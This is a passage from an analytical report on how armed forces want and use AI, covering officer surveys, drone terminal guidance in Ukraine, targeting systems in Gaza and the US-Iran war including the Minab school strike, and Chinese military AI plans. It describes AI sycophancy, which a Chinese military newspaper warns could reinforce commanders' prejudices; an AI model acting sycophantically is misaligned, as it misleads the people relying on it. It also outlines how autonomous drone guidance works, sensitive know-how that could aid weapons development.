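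The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, even though it was no more likely to be right. This habit is sensible if such descriptions are accurate, but officers who shared it would depend heavily on other people to test advisers honestly.

Human control is also harder in a headquarters than in this experiment. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, but a staff officer who asks an agent for a plan usually starts with the agent's version and may never form an independent view. Making officers sketch their own solution first could help, but it would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

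Better agents may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Not every study finds that machine advice affects people. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed Australian officer cadets video clips in 2024 and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those an AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the cadets' decisions in either of two rounds, which had 54 and 27 cadets.

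Samples that small could easily miss a moderate effect. The scenes were also simple enough that cadets could see for themselves whether someone was holding a rifle or a camera. An officer can't check an agent's summary of 1,000 intelligence reports at a glance.

### Who answered, and when

Ministers, senior commanders and procurement officials, not students at military colleges, decide what armed forces buy, and they may want AI that junior officers dislike. But Galliott and Wyatt warn that a unit whose lieutenant distrusts a robot is likely to leave it behind, even if doctrine requires its use. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, also argue that cadets' views matter because their generation will be the first to use autonomous systems routinely.

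Apart from the Finnish survey, most of this research concerns weapons or identifying targets. Galliott and Wyatt suggested studying whether attitudes change when the machine is a digital assistant that sorts intelligence for a battalion's command post. An officer could reject an autonomous weapon and welcome that assistant without contradiction.

The answers may also be out of date. The Australian survey took place before useful language models were available, and the war college experiments were run less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The West Point cadets took part seven months before GenAI.mil opened. Officers who now use a model every day may trust it more because it has saved them hours, or less because they have seen its mistakes.

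None of these surveys included a question on whether officers would give up a better agent next year if their adversaries had to do the same. That question would be more useful for an agreement on AI.

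## AI in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

How armed forces use AI in wartime reflects what they want from it, although the enemy limits their choices. The forces fighting in Ukraine have used AI mainly to steer drones. Israel in Gaza and the United States in its 2026 war with Iran used it mainly to help headquarters decide what to strike.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which send video by radio to a pilot who steers by sending commands back. Jammers break this link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The signal also weakens as the drone descends, because hills, trees and buildings get in the way. Pilots are therefore likely to lose control in the last few seconds, when a small error makes the drone miss.

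Terminal guidance lets a computer steer the drone in the last seconds of its flight. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. Software stores the marked object's appearance and looks for it in each new frame of video. If the object drifts left, the software turns the drone left until the object is centred again, repeating this many times a second until the drone hits. The camera and computer are both on board, so the process continues if the radio link fails. But smoke or trees can hide the target, and the software may switch to a similar vehicle nearby.

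*Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes the phase in which a drone acts alone as the final several hundred metres of its flight. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so this phase is brief, and a person has already chosen the target. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon.

Longer-range drones also need help reaching the target area because jamming disrupts satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains that software compares the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position. On the final approach, the drone switches from manual to onboard control and searches its video for military equipment.

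Jamming is the main reason drones in Ukraine use AI guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex describes a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and says it would have been impossible without AI guidance. Trench Art reports that such guidance became common on FPV drones in 2025 and on medium-range drones in 2026. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't block, so the pilot keeps control all the way to the target. Autonomy is therefore only one way to meet the demand for reliable hits that jamming evidently creates.

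AI seems to have made Ukrainian drones much more accurate. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a think tank's finding that AI models retrained on combat data made the drones three or four times as likely to hit their targets.

The Hornet is a Ukrainian-operated loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that puts the Hornet's success rate above 80%. That figure may be too high, because the channel would struggle to count the Hornets that missed. The channel has no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, but it may want to alarm Russian commanders into improving their defences.

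Finding a target is harder than following one. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. A drone that found half of the targets in its area and hit 80% of those would hit 40% of the total. According to the article, the risk of killing civilians is another reason Ukrainian companies leave the order to strike to an operator.

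### Spiderweb, the V2U and the Hornet

Some systems go further than terminal guidance. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course without a radio link, recognise and prioritise targets, and detonate by themselves. The operation was arguably still semi-autonomous, since people had chosen the target groups.

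Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it an autonomous loitering munition that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. If that is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Its autonomy is still bounded, because it searches for a target on a single flight and destroys itself at the end.

The Hornet is harder to classify. Janes describes its optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but it isn't clear from published figures how often an operator confirms the target. Ukraine may be using thousands of weapons in a way that the Pentagon would call autonomous. Such questions can stay unresolved for years. In 2021 a UN report suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously.

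Most drones have limited autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) said that machine learning is easiest to put on a drone for predictable tasks that need little processing power or memory, such as terminal guidance. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically didn't carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging a target. It reported much more automation in intelligence work, where AI had replaced 99% of the human labour needed to extract information from audio and text.

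### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's best-known AI systems in Gaza are decision-support systems, software that gathers information or proposes options for a human decision-maker. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender identifies people. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

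According to those officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned what known militants had in common, such as changing phones often or being in certain WhatsApp groups, and searched for the same signs in everyone else. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample and found that it was correct about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

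The army reportedly let officers treat Lavender's list almost as an order. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour per name. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army also accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant.

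The Gospel similarly increased the supply of buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, said in an interview that they had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 in a single day during the 2021 war.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure don't always follow the rules. The army hasn't published records of how long officers spent on each target, so outsiders can't verify either account.

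Lavender and the Gospel are narrow systems that can't plan an operation or write an order. Neither could strike anything without a person's approval. Yet according to the officers, Lavender's output in effect determined who would die, because the people who could reject a name rarely did more than glance at it. An agreement that restricted only general-purpose agents would not cover either system.

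General-purpose models seem to have come later. In March 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations so that it could answer questions about the people the unit was monitoring.

### The Maven Smart System in Iran

When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, it used a much broader platform, the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it turns raw data into a strike.

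Maven first puts drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals, documents and other information on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024 and probably uses more now. Image-recognition models then search the pictures for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are supposed to confirm the labels.

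When a user selects a target, another program proposes aircraft or other weapons that could attack it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same system. Before Maven, staff moved this information between separate systems by hand, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

A language model lets users question all this material in plain English. CSIS describes models that help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action and look for patterns among thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude reportedly filled this role during the war, even though the company's dispute with the Pentagon had led President Trump to give agencies six months to stop using it. Palantir also offers a tool for making assistants within Maven. An anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold gain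 in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but CSIS gives no measurements to support either figure. CSIS relied partly on Palantir's unpublished documents and demonstrations, which are better evidence of what Maven can do than of how staffs used it in the war.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. The increase can't be due to software alone, since a force also needs enough aircraft and missiles. The total reached 13,000 within a month, or roughly 430 a day, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was nearly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor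 that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

### The Minab school strike

The first day's targets included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission found that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

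The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. According to Just Security, satellite images show that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that fences, bright paint and playgrounds were added afterward. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that some former officials blame people rather than software. They say the base was probably on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts missed the changes in the images or failed to record them. An internet search would have turned up the school, so on this account using more AI might have prevented the strike on it.

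The Los Angeles Times instead found that databases had not been connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded the change in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates.

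Commanders may also have known that the information was unreliable. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development software. If so, the software worked at least in part, and people overrode its warnings.

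Bloomberg attributes a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's investigation found that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm didn't assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

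These explanations are mostly compatible. The analyst's correction never reached the database, Maven drew on the old label, commanders ignored the warnings to check it, and the people using the list trusted it. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be true in that Maven worked as designed on the data it received, but a seven-year-old record can look more reliable when it appears in a new list of recommendations.

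The role of the language model, Claude, is still unclear. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* quotes US officials as saying that Claude works with Maven but doesn't directly create targets. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

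The available evidence suggests that Claude played a small role or none, because the false label existed years before Claude did. A model could have summarised the file on the site without flagging its age, or helped rank the site among the day's priorities. Only logs of the staff's prompts and the model's responses could rule that out.

### Whether human approval was a real check

Defenders of these systems stress that people kept the final decision. A Central Command spokesman said in NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". CSIS thinks Maven can speed up targeting without reducing the quality of judgment. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a person made the final decision on Minab.

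They also make a good point that, although a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, officers could have had longer for each. Many people worked in parallel, and many of the targets were probably fixed sites that analysts had listed and lawyers had examined long before the war. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

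Critics doubt this amounts to control. Feldstein said operators get very little time to check whether a target is legitimate. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) said the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

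The critics seem right about Minab, but speed is only part of the reason. If rechecking each of the first 1,000 sites took 30 minutes, 50 analysts could have checked them all in ten hours. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and thousands of people in the US military work on target lists, so the Pentagon had the time and staff to do this. Jack Shanahan, the general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

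People at Central Command could have refused the target, but they don't appear to have had an independent source of information about it. If ten officers review a site using the same wrong record, they are little more likely than one officer to catch the error. Automation bias makes this problem worse, but an officer without it would also have approved the school based on that record.

In Gaza, if the officers' account is accurate, the people approving targets barely checked whether they were militants. In Ukraine, a pilot who marks a tank on a video feed can usually see that it is a tank. That is a much better check, even though the drone then finishes the attack alone. Humans therefore probably had more control over many of Ukraine's self-steering drones than over the target lists that headquarters produced in Gaza and Iran.

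### Bounded weapons and broader headquarters

The public evidence from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran roughly shows narrow autonomy in weapons and general models in headquarters. This is what we would expect if armed forces want predictable weapons and broadly competent staff software.

| War | AI in weapons | AI in headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Mostly terminal guidance; the V2U, and perhaps the Hornet, can choose targets | Software that extracts intelligence from sound and text |
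| Gaza | Little public evidence of weapons choosing targets | Narrow systems that rank people and buildings; a language model in development by 2025 |
| Iran (US forces) | Little public evidence of weapons choosing targets | Image recognition, ranking software and language models on one platform |

The pattern is clearest in Iran. The Pentagon's moves to replace Claude also suggest demand for general models. According to a government legal brief described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*, Project Maven was using xAI's Grok for operations against Iran. CSIS reports agreements with several other suppliers for classified work. Officials made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026 and requested $2.3 billion for it and a related battle management platform in fiscal 2027.

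But as far as anyone has reported, these models worked as AI services, not as agents with standing objectives. Albergotti describes Claude scanning and summarising documents for Maven. People familiar with Palantir's plans expect language models to do more of the planning in future, and perhaps to make targeting decisions. The war is therefore good evidence that headquarters want broadly competent AI, but much weaker evidence that they want to give it authority.

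Ukraine's restraint on weapon autonomy may not last either. Cheap drones carry little computing power, and their software misses camouflaged vehicles, so a human operator is often the best available means of finding targets. If target recognition improves, commanders will have less reason to wait for an operator. It is impressive that Ukraine has held back from full autonomy in most of its weapons during more than four years of a war for survival, but nobody can say how much of this was due to principle and how much to the limits of its cameras and software.

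Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. A simple program limited to comparing each proposed target with public maps might have identified the school.

### Secrecy and selective reporting

The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows such a strike, although another official said the internal investigation was meant to replace it.

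Minab is also unusual because a destroyed school attracts reporters, satellite analysts and a UN mission. A mistaken strike on a warehouse or a family home might never become public. Nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate from one well-documented mistake among 13,000 targets. The best public figures on Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Air Force Times cites. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The models have probably improved since, and the figures don't cover old records such as the one for the school.

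Public accounts of AI in Ukraine are biased towards success. Ministries and manufacturers describe strikes that worked, partly because they hope to sell the technology abroad. Much of the public information about Russian systems comes from Ukrainian intelligence. The Israeli officers who described Lavender were anonymous and may have wanted to shift blame onto a machine or their commanders.

Secrecy can also keep information from the armed forces themselves. Lewis argues that a military can't know whether its AI tools are helping unless it assesses the effects of the operations that use them. CNN's sources said Central Command restricted the Minab interviews to a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

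## What is known of China's armed forces

A limit on general-purpose agents would probably fail if China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) insisted on having them, because the Pentagon would then insist on them too. Chinese officers rarely answer foreign surveys, and no public auditor reports on the PLA's programmes, so outsiders have to infer what it wants from what Chinese officers, officials and companies publish.

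### What open sources can miss

Military journals are the most candid of these sources, because officers and engineers write in them for each other. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 Chinese articles published between 2020 and 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Only 20 of the 59 came from people affiliated with the PLA, and few of the writers would know about secret programmes. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated a recommendation to improve something as a sign that the writer thought it was weak. This is sensible but may exaggerate the writers' doubts, since engineers also recommend improving things that work.

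The PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles by keyword. The newspaper publishes nothing without authorisation, so its articles are evidence of what the institution is willing to endorse, not of what officers privately think.

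Purchase notices are better evidence of demand. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analysed over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, partly to attract companies that had never worked for it. Secret projects are therefore missing, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. The study didn't count requests by type because many were too vague to classify. A request doesn't prove that anybody delivered the product, but a contract award at least shows that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one.

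Patents and technical papers are weaker evidence, since a university can patent a system that no military unit ever uses. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, warns that developers of military AI tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well the tools work.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese officials divide the PLA's modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization connected them through networks. The third phase, intelligentization, means using AI and related technologies throughout the force. In 2017, President Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed up this phase. But Bresnick notes that the PLA has never issued official guidance on how to fight an intelligentized war, and that definitions of the term are deliberately vague.

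Probasco and colleagues describe a doctrine in which the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking the critical points of its military system, such as headquarters, sensors and communication networks, and would use AI to help find them. To judge whether hitting a satellite station would do more harm than hitting a fuel depot, a planner has to combine knowledge of space, logistics and the enemy's habits. That favours broad AI competence in headquarters, though many separate tools could provide it.

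The PLA Daily describes AI as an assistant that sorts data and drafts options for a commander, who makes the decision. According to Lim, the number of articles explicitly reserving the final decision for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. This was only slightly faster than the growth in coverage linking AI to command, which roughly tripled over the same period. The newspaper's usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Western critics make a similar objection to treating agents as subordinates.

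Some officers appear to want more than narrow weapon autonomy. PLA researchers hope eventually to build a "command brain", but regard AI-enabled command as a distant prospect, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. In August 2026 the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, a major general, argued in a leading defence journal that algorithms should produce optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. It is unclear whether the major general meant decisions to fire or lesser ones, such as where to point a radar. A Ukrainian-language report, *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars* (Syzov, 2026), describes both this article and another in the same issue, which proposed that algorithms help commanders develop their own plans.

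In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma 2026, in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The PLA could follow that instruction with drones that have narrow autonomy, general-purpose AI agents, or both.

### What China would forbid

China has been more precise about weapons. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to United Nations talks in Geneva, proposes banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it says have five features, and regulating "acceptable" ones.

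| Feature | Meaning | Example of a system without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Unarmed reconnaissance drone |
| Autonomy | No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Drone whose pilot marks the target |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Drone with a working abort command |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Harpy, which attacks only radars |
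| Evolution | It learns by itself from its surroundings and exceeds human expectations | Missile whose software stays the same in flight |

The proposed ban covers only weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with four of them wouldn't be banned. A simple land mine kills whoever steps on it, without anyone's control, and usually can't be switched off, but the ban wouldn't cover it because it doesn't learn. The ban also wouldn't cover a swarm that hunted soldiers through a city without any human involvement, if its software stayed fixed or its makers included a way to call it off.

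No sensible commander would want a weapon that met all five conditions, since it might kill the commander's own troops and nobody could stop it. China says the list isn't exhaustive, but if a weapon must meet all the conditions to be banned, adding a sixth would make the ban even narrower.

Under China's definition, acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A drone that has lost its radio link to jamming wouldn't meet that standard, but it would count as unacceptable only if it also had the other features of unacceptable weapons. China doesn't explain how to treat weapons that fit neither category, which probably include many of the most useful ones. Each country would decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons.

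The proposal is therefore very weak evidence of restraint. It also wouldn't restrict planning agents at headquarters, because it only concerns platforms with a lethal payload. The criteria hadn't changed by the 2025 talks, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). In November 2025, 156 states supported a UN resolution urging progress towards a binding agreement. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. China says it supports a binding treaty once "conditions are mature", which includes agreement on definitions. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the latest round ended in November 2026 without settling whether future measures would be binding, mainly because of American and Russian opposition.

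### What the PLA is trying to buy

The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied range from noise filters for sonar to systems that would follow world events for strategic planners. Many are for narrow tools. The targeting requests mostly concern finding, identifying and tracking objects, especially ships and submarines. Others are for software to predict social unrest, make and detect deepfakes, or translate Ukrainian documents.

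A few requests are closer to general-purpose AI. One was for coordinating "general and domain-specific intelligent models", using large foundation models that handle text, speech, images, video and code. Another was for software to help operational commanders plan responses to major events. A third was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. These descriptions would fit either a collection of AI services or an agent, and none specifies how much the software may do without approval.

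Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave contractors only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is experimenting widely and doesn't expect every project to succeed. The 9,000 requests are therefore much weaker evidence of settled demand than they appear.

Reuters examined hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records for an investigation published in October 2025 and republished by The Jerusalem Post. A dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of general-purpose language models, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Some two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that could recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. One university patent described using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions about which small aircraft to attack, so military use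 of general-purpose models may extend beyond headquarters.

Military use of DeepSeek has grown since then, or at least become more visible. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* links DeepSeek's appeal to "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The PLA can download DeepSeek's models and run them on its own computers, so no supplier can withdraw them in a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

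Reuters reported a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that a system based on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. The comparison is odd because the planners would have to finish a scenario every 17 seconds, which is too fast for serious thought. The claimed rate for the software is over 200 a second, so an ordinary simulation probably did most of the assessment, with the language model setting it up or summarising the results.

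Hardware might limit what the PLA can do with AI. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked academics that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips, which the United States has barred from export to China since 2022, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's alternative. The dates of purchase are unknown, so the applications don't show that the controls failed. A senior colonel who leads a military research centre told Reuters that the restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

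### The AI commander

In the best-known Chinese experiment, researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College gave a virtual commander supreme command of all branches of the PLA in computer wargames. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws, and confined it to the laboratory. Chen described the experiment in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* (2024).

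A virtual commander lets researchers run far more games than busy generals could attend, so the experiment shows interest in studying machine command but is poor evidence that the PLA wants a machine to command real troops. Chen writes that Chinese rules forbid machine command of troops because only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA, while drones and robot dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire.

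CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes a newer agent, meant for use in the real headquarters of battalions, units of several hundred soldiers. It comes from a team linked to the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the agent made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults. If that means 43% less time, a ten-minute decision would take under six minutes. The 90% in the title refers to how accurately the agent picked out relevant information, not to how often its decisions were good.

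CW Pakistan says the PLA has reportedly deployed the agent, whereas The Defense Post says the PLA is testing it. Testing seems more likely because the published results come from simulations. News reports have exaggerated such papers before. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the South China Morning Post turned a paper by PLA researchers into a story about a military AI that didn't exist. The supposed experiments consisted of typing prompts into a chatbot and recording its answers.

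Language models also appear in other planning software. Defense One describes Aiwu LLM+, an assistant from a police engineering university that combines a language model with other data analysis to plan tasks within command systems.

### Central control and distrust of officers

Analysts could draw two opposite predictions from how the PLA commands its forces. According to Probasco and colleagues, Chinese leaders see AI decision support as a way to make up for weaknesses in the officer corps. The same researchers write in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that leaders don't trust the chain of command and worry that it will be overmatched in a fast-moving war. A general who doubts the judgment of battalion commanders might prefer to rely on copies of an AI planner that headquarters has tested.

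Xi's purges could strengthen this motive. By August 2026 only two of the Central Military Commission's seven seats were filled, by Xi and an officer who had spent his career in discipline inspection. Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on machines to offset the loss of experienced commanders.

The Party's demand for control supports the opposite prediction. An agent with discretion would be one more subordinate whose loyalty the Party couldn't be sure of, and its developers would gain influence over military decisions. The PLA's structure may also prevent it from benefiting from agents' speed. Political commissars, the Party's representatives in military units, have the same authority as commanders. The analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that this arrangement may hinder rapid decisions with AI. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, similarly thinks that centralised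 decision-making may limit the PLA's use of decision support.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about competence and the second about authority. A leadership that trusts neither its officers nor its machines could use a very capable AI planner at the top without letting it issue orders. The planner might even help the leadership supervise officers, for instance by comparing a unit's reported readiness with its fuel use.

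They do conflict over what happens when communications fail. Western armies with mission command would expect a cut-off battalion to improvise. Chinese leaders who distrust improvisation might prefer an agent that follows instructions written in advance, or accept that the battalion does less. No public document seems to show which they would choose.

The PLA Daily offers little direct support for either prediction. Lim found almost no articles suggesting that AI should replace weak commanders. But when the newspaper's writers defend human command, they use operational arguments over 20 times as often as arguments about Party control. They may take the Party's authority for granted, so the rarity of political arguments doesn't show that leaders are unconcerned about control.

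### Chinese officers' doubts

The specialists whose articles Bresnick studied shared many worries with their Western counterparts. They described AI as best suited to specific, clearly bounded tasks, and complained that neural networks were hard to explain, predict and control. Some feared that machines would fire on friendly forces or start a war by accident. Taken at face value, these views favour bounded tools. But the articles date from before the PLA could use modern language models, so they are weak evidence of views on general-purpose agents today.

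Their concerns about data have held up better. China hasn't fought a major war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data of its own to train models on. Experts at a naval academy said that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitises it. Exercises provide more data, but they lack the scale and intensity of war.

False reporting could be an even bigger problem for planning software. Suppose a brigade with 100 armoured vehicles reports that 90 work when only 60 do. Software that relies on the report will send the brigade on a job that needs 90. Better reasoning won't help unless the software has other evidence, such as repair records. False reports threaten staff work more than target recognition, because sensor data are less vulnerable to this kind of lie.

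Military regulations issued at the end of 2025 warned against fabricating training results, so the leadership knows that officers do this. The PLA Daily mentioned data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in the whole of 2025. Yet Lim found no article linking officers' fear of the purges to the quality of the data that military AI would use. Editors probably couldn't print that criticism, so officers may still have noticed the problem.

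The PLA Daily has also warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that a June article in the newspaper called this a "severe threat" to command decisions, because a model could reinforce a commander's prejudices and ignore alternatives. The problem seems especially serious in a force whose officers already have reasons to tell superiors what they want to hear. The same article said that generative AI was rapidly entering command, intelligence and wargaming, so it is also evidence of adoption. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025) reports that the newspaper had earlier doubted whether autonomous decision-making could cope with changing combat conditions.

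### Chinese and American evidence compared

The public record suggests that the Chinese and American militaries are both interested in increasingly autonomous drones and in broadly capable AI for headquarters. Officials in both countries say that people will keep control of force, but the rules are loose enough to permit a great deal of autonomy. Both militaries also buy from commercial developers and want results within months. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul found Chinese requests that closely resembled American programmes for cheap drones and for linking the armed services' networks. This may be because both militaries face the same problems, but Chinese specialists also follow American projects closely, and some of the requests may imitate them.

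The evidence of actual use is far stronger for the United States than for China. Most of the Pentagon's staff have used general models, and American forces have used them in a war. The evidence for China consists of a dozen DeepSeek tenders and some prototypes, and China has not fought a recent war. The gap exists partly because China is more secretive, so it doesn't show that Chinese headquarters want general models less.

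The two militaries may also want such models for different reasons. American officials mostly talk about speed and saving staff time, whereas Chinese leaders may also want to compensate for officers they don't trust. If so, a limit on AI capability would deprive the PLA of something the Pentagon can get from experienced people. But Chinese models still trail the best American ones, and a freeze that bound both countries would stop that gap from growing. Chinese planners could reasonably see a freeze as protection against falling further behind or as a way to lock in an American lead, and the public documents don't show which view would prevail.
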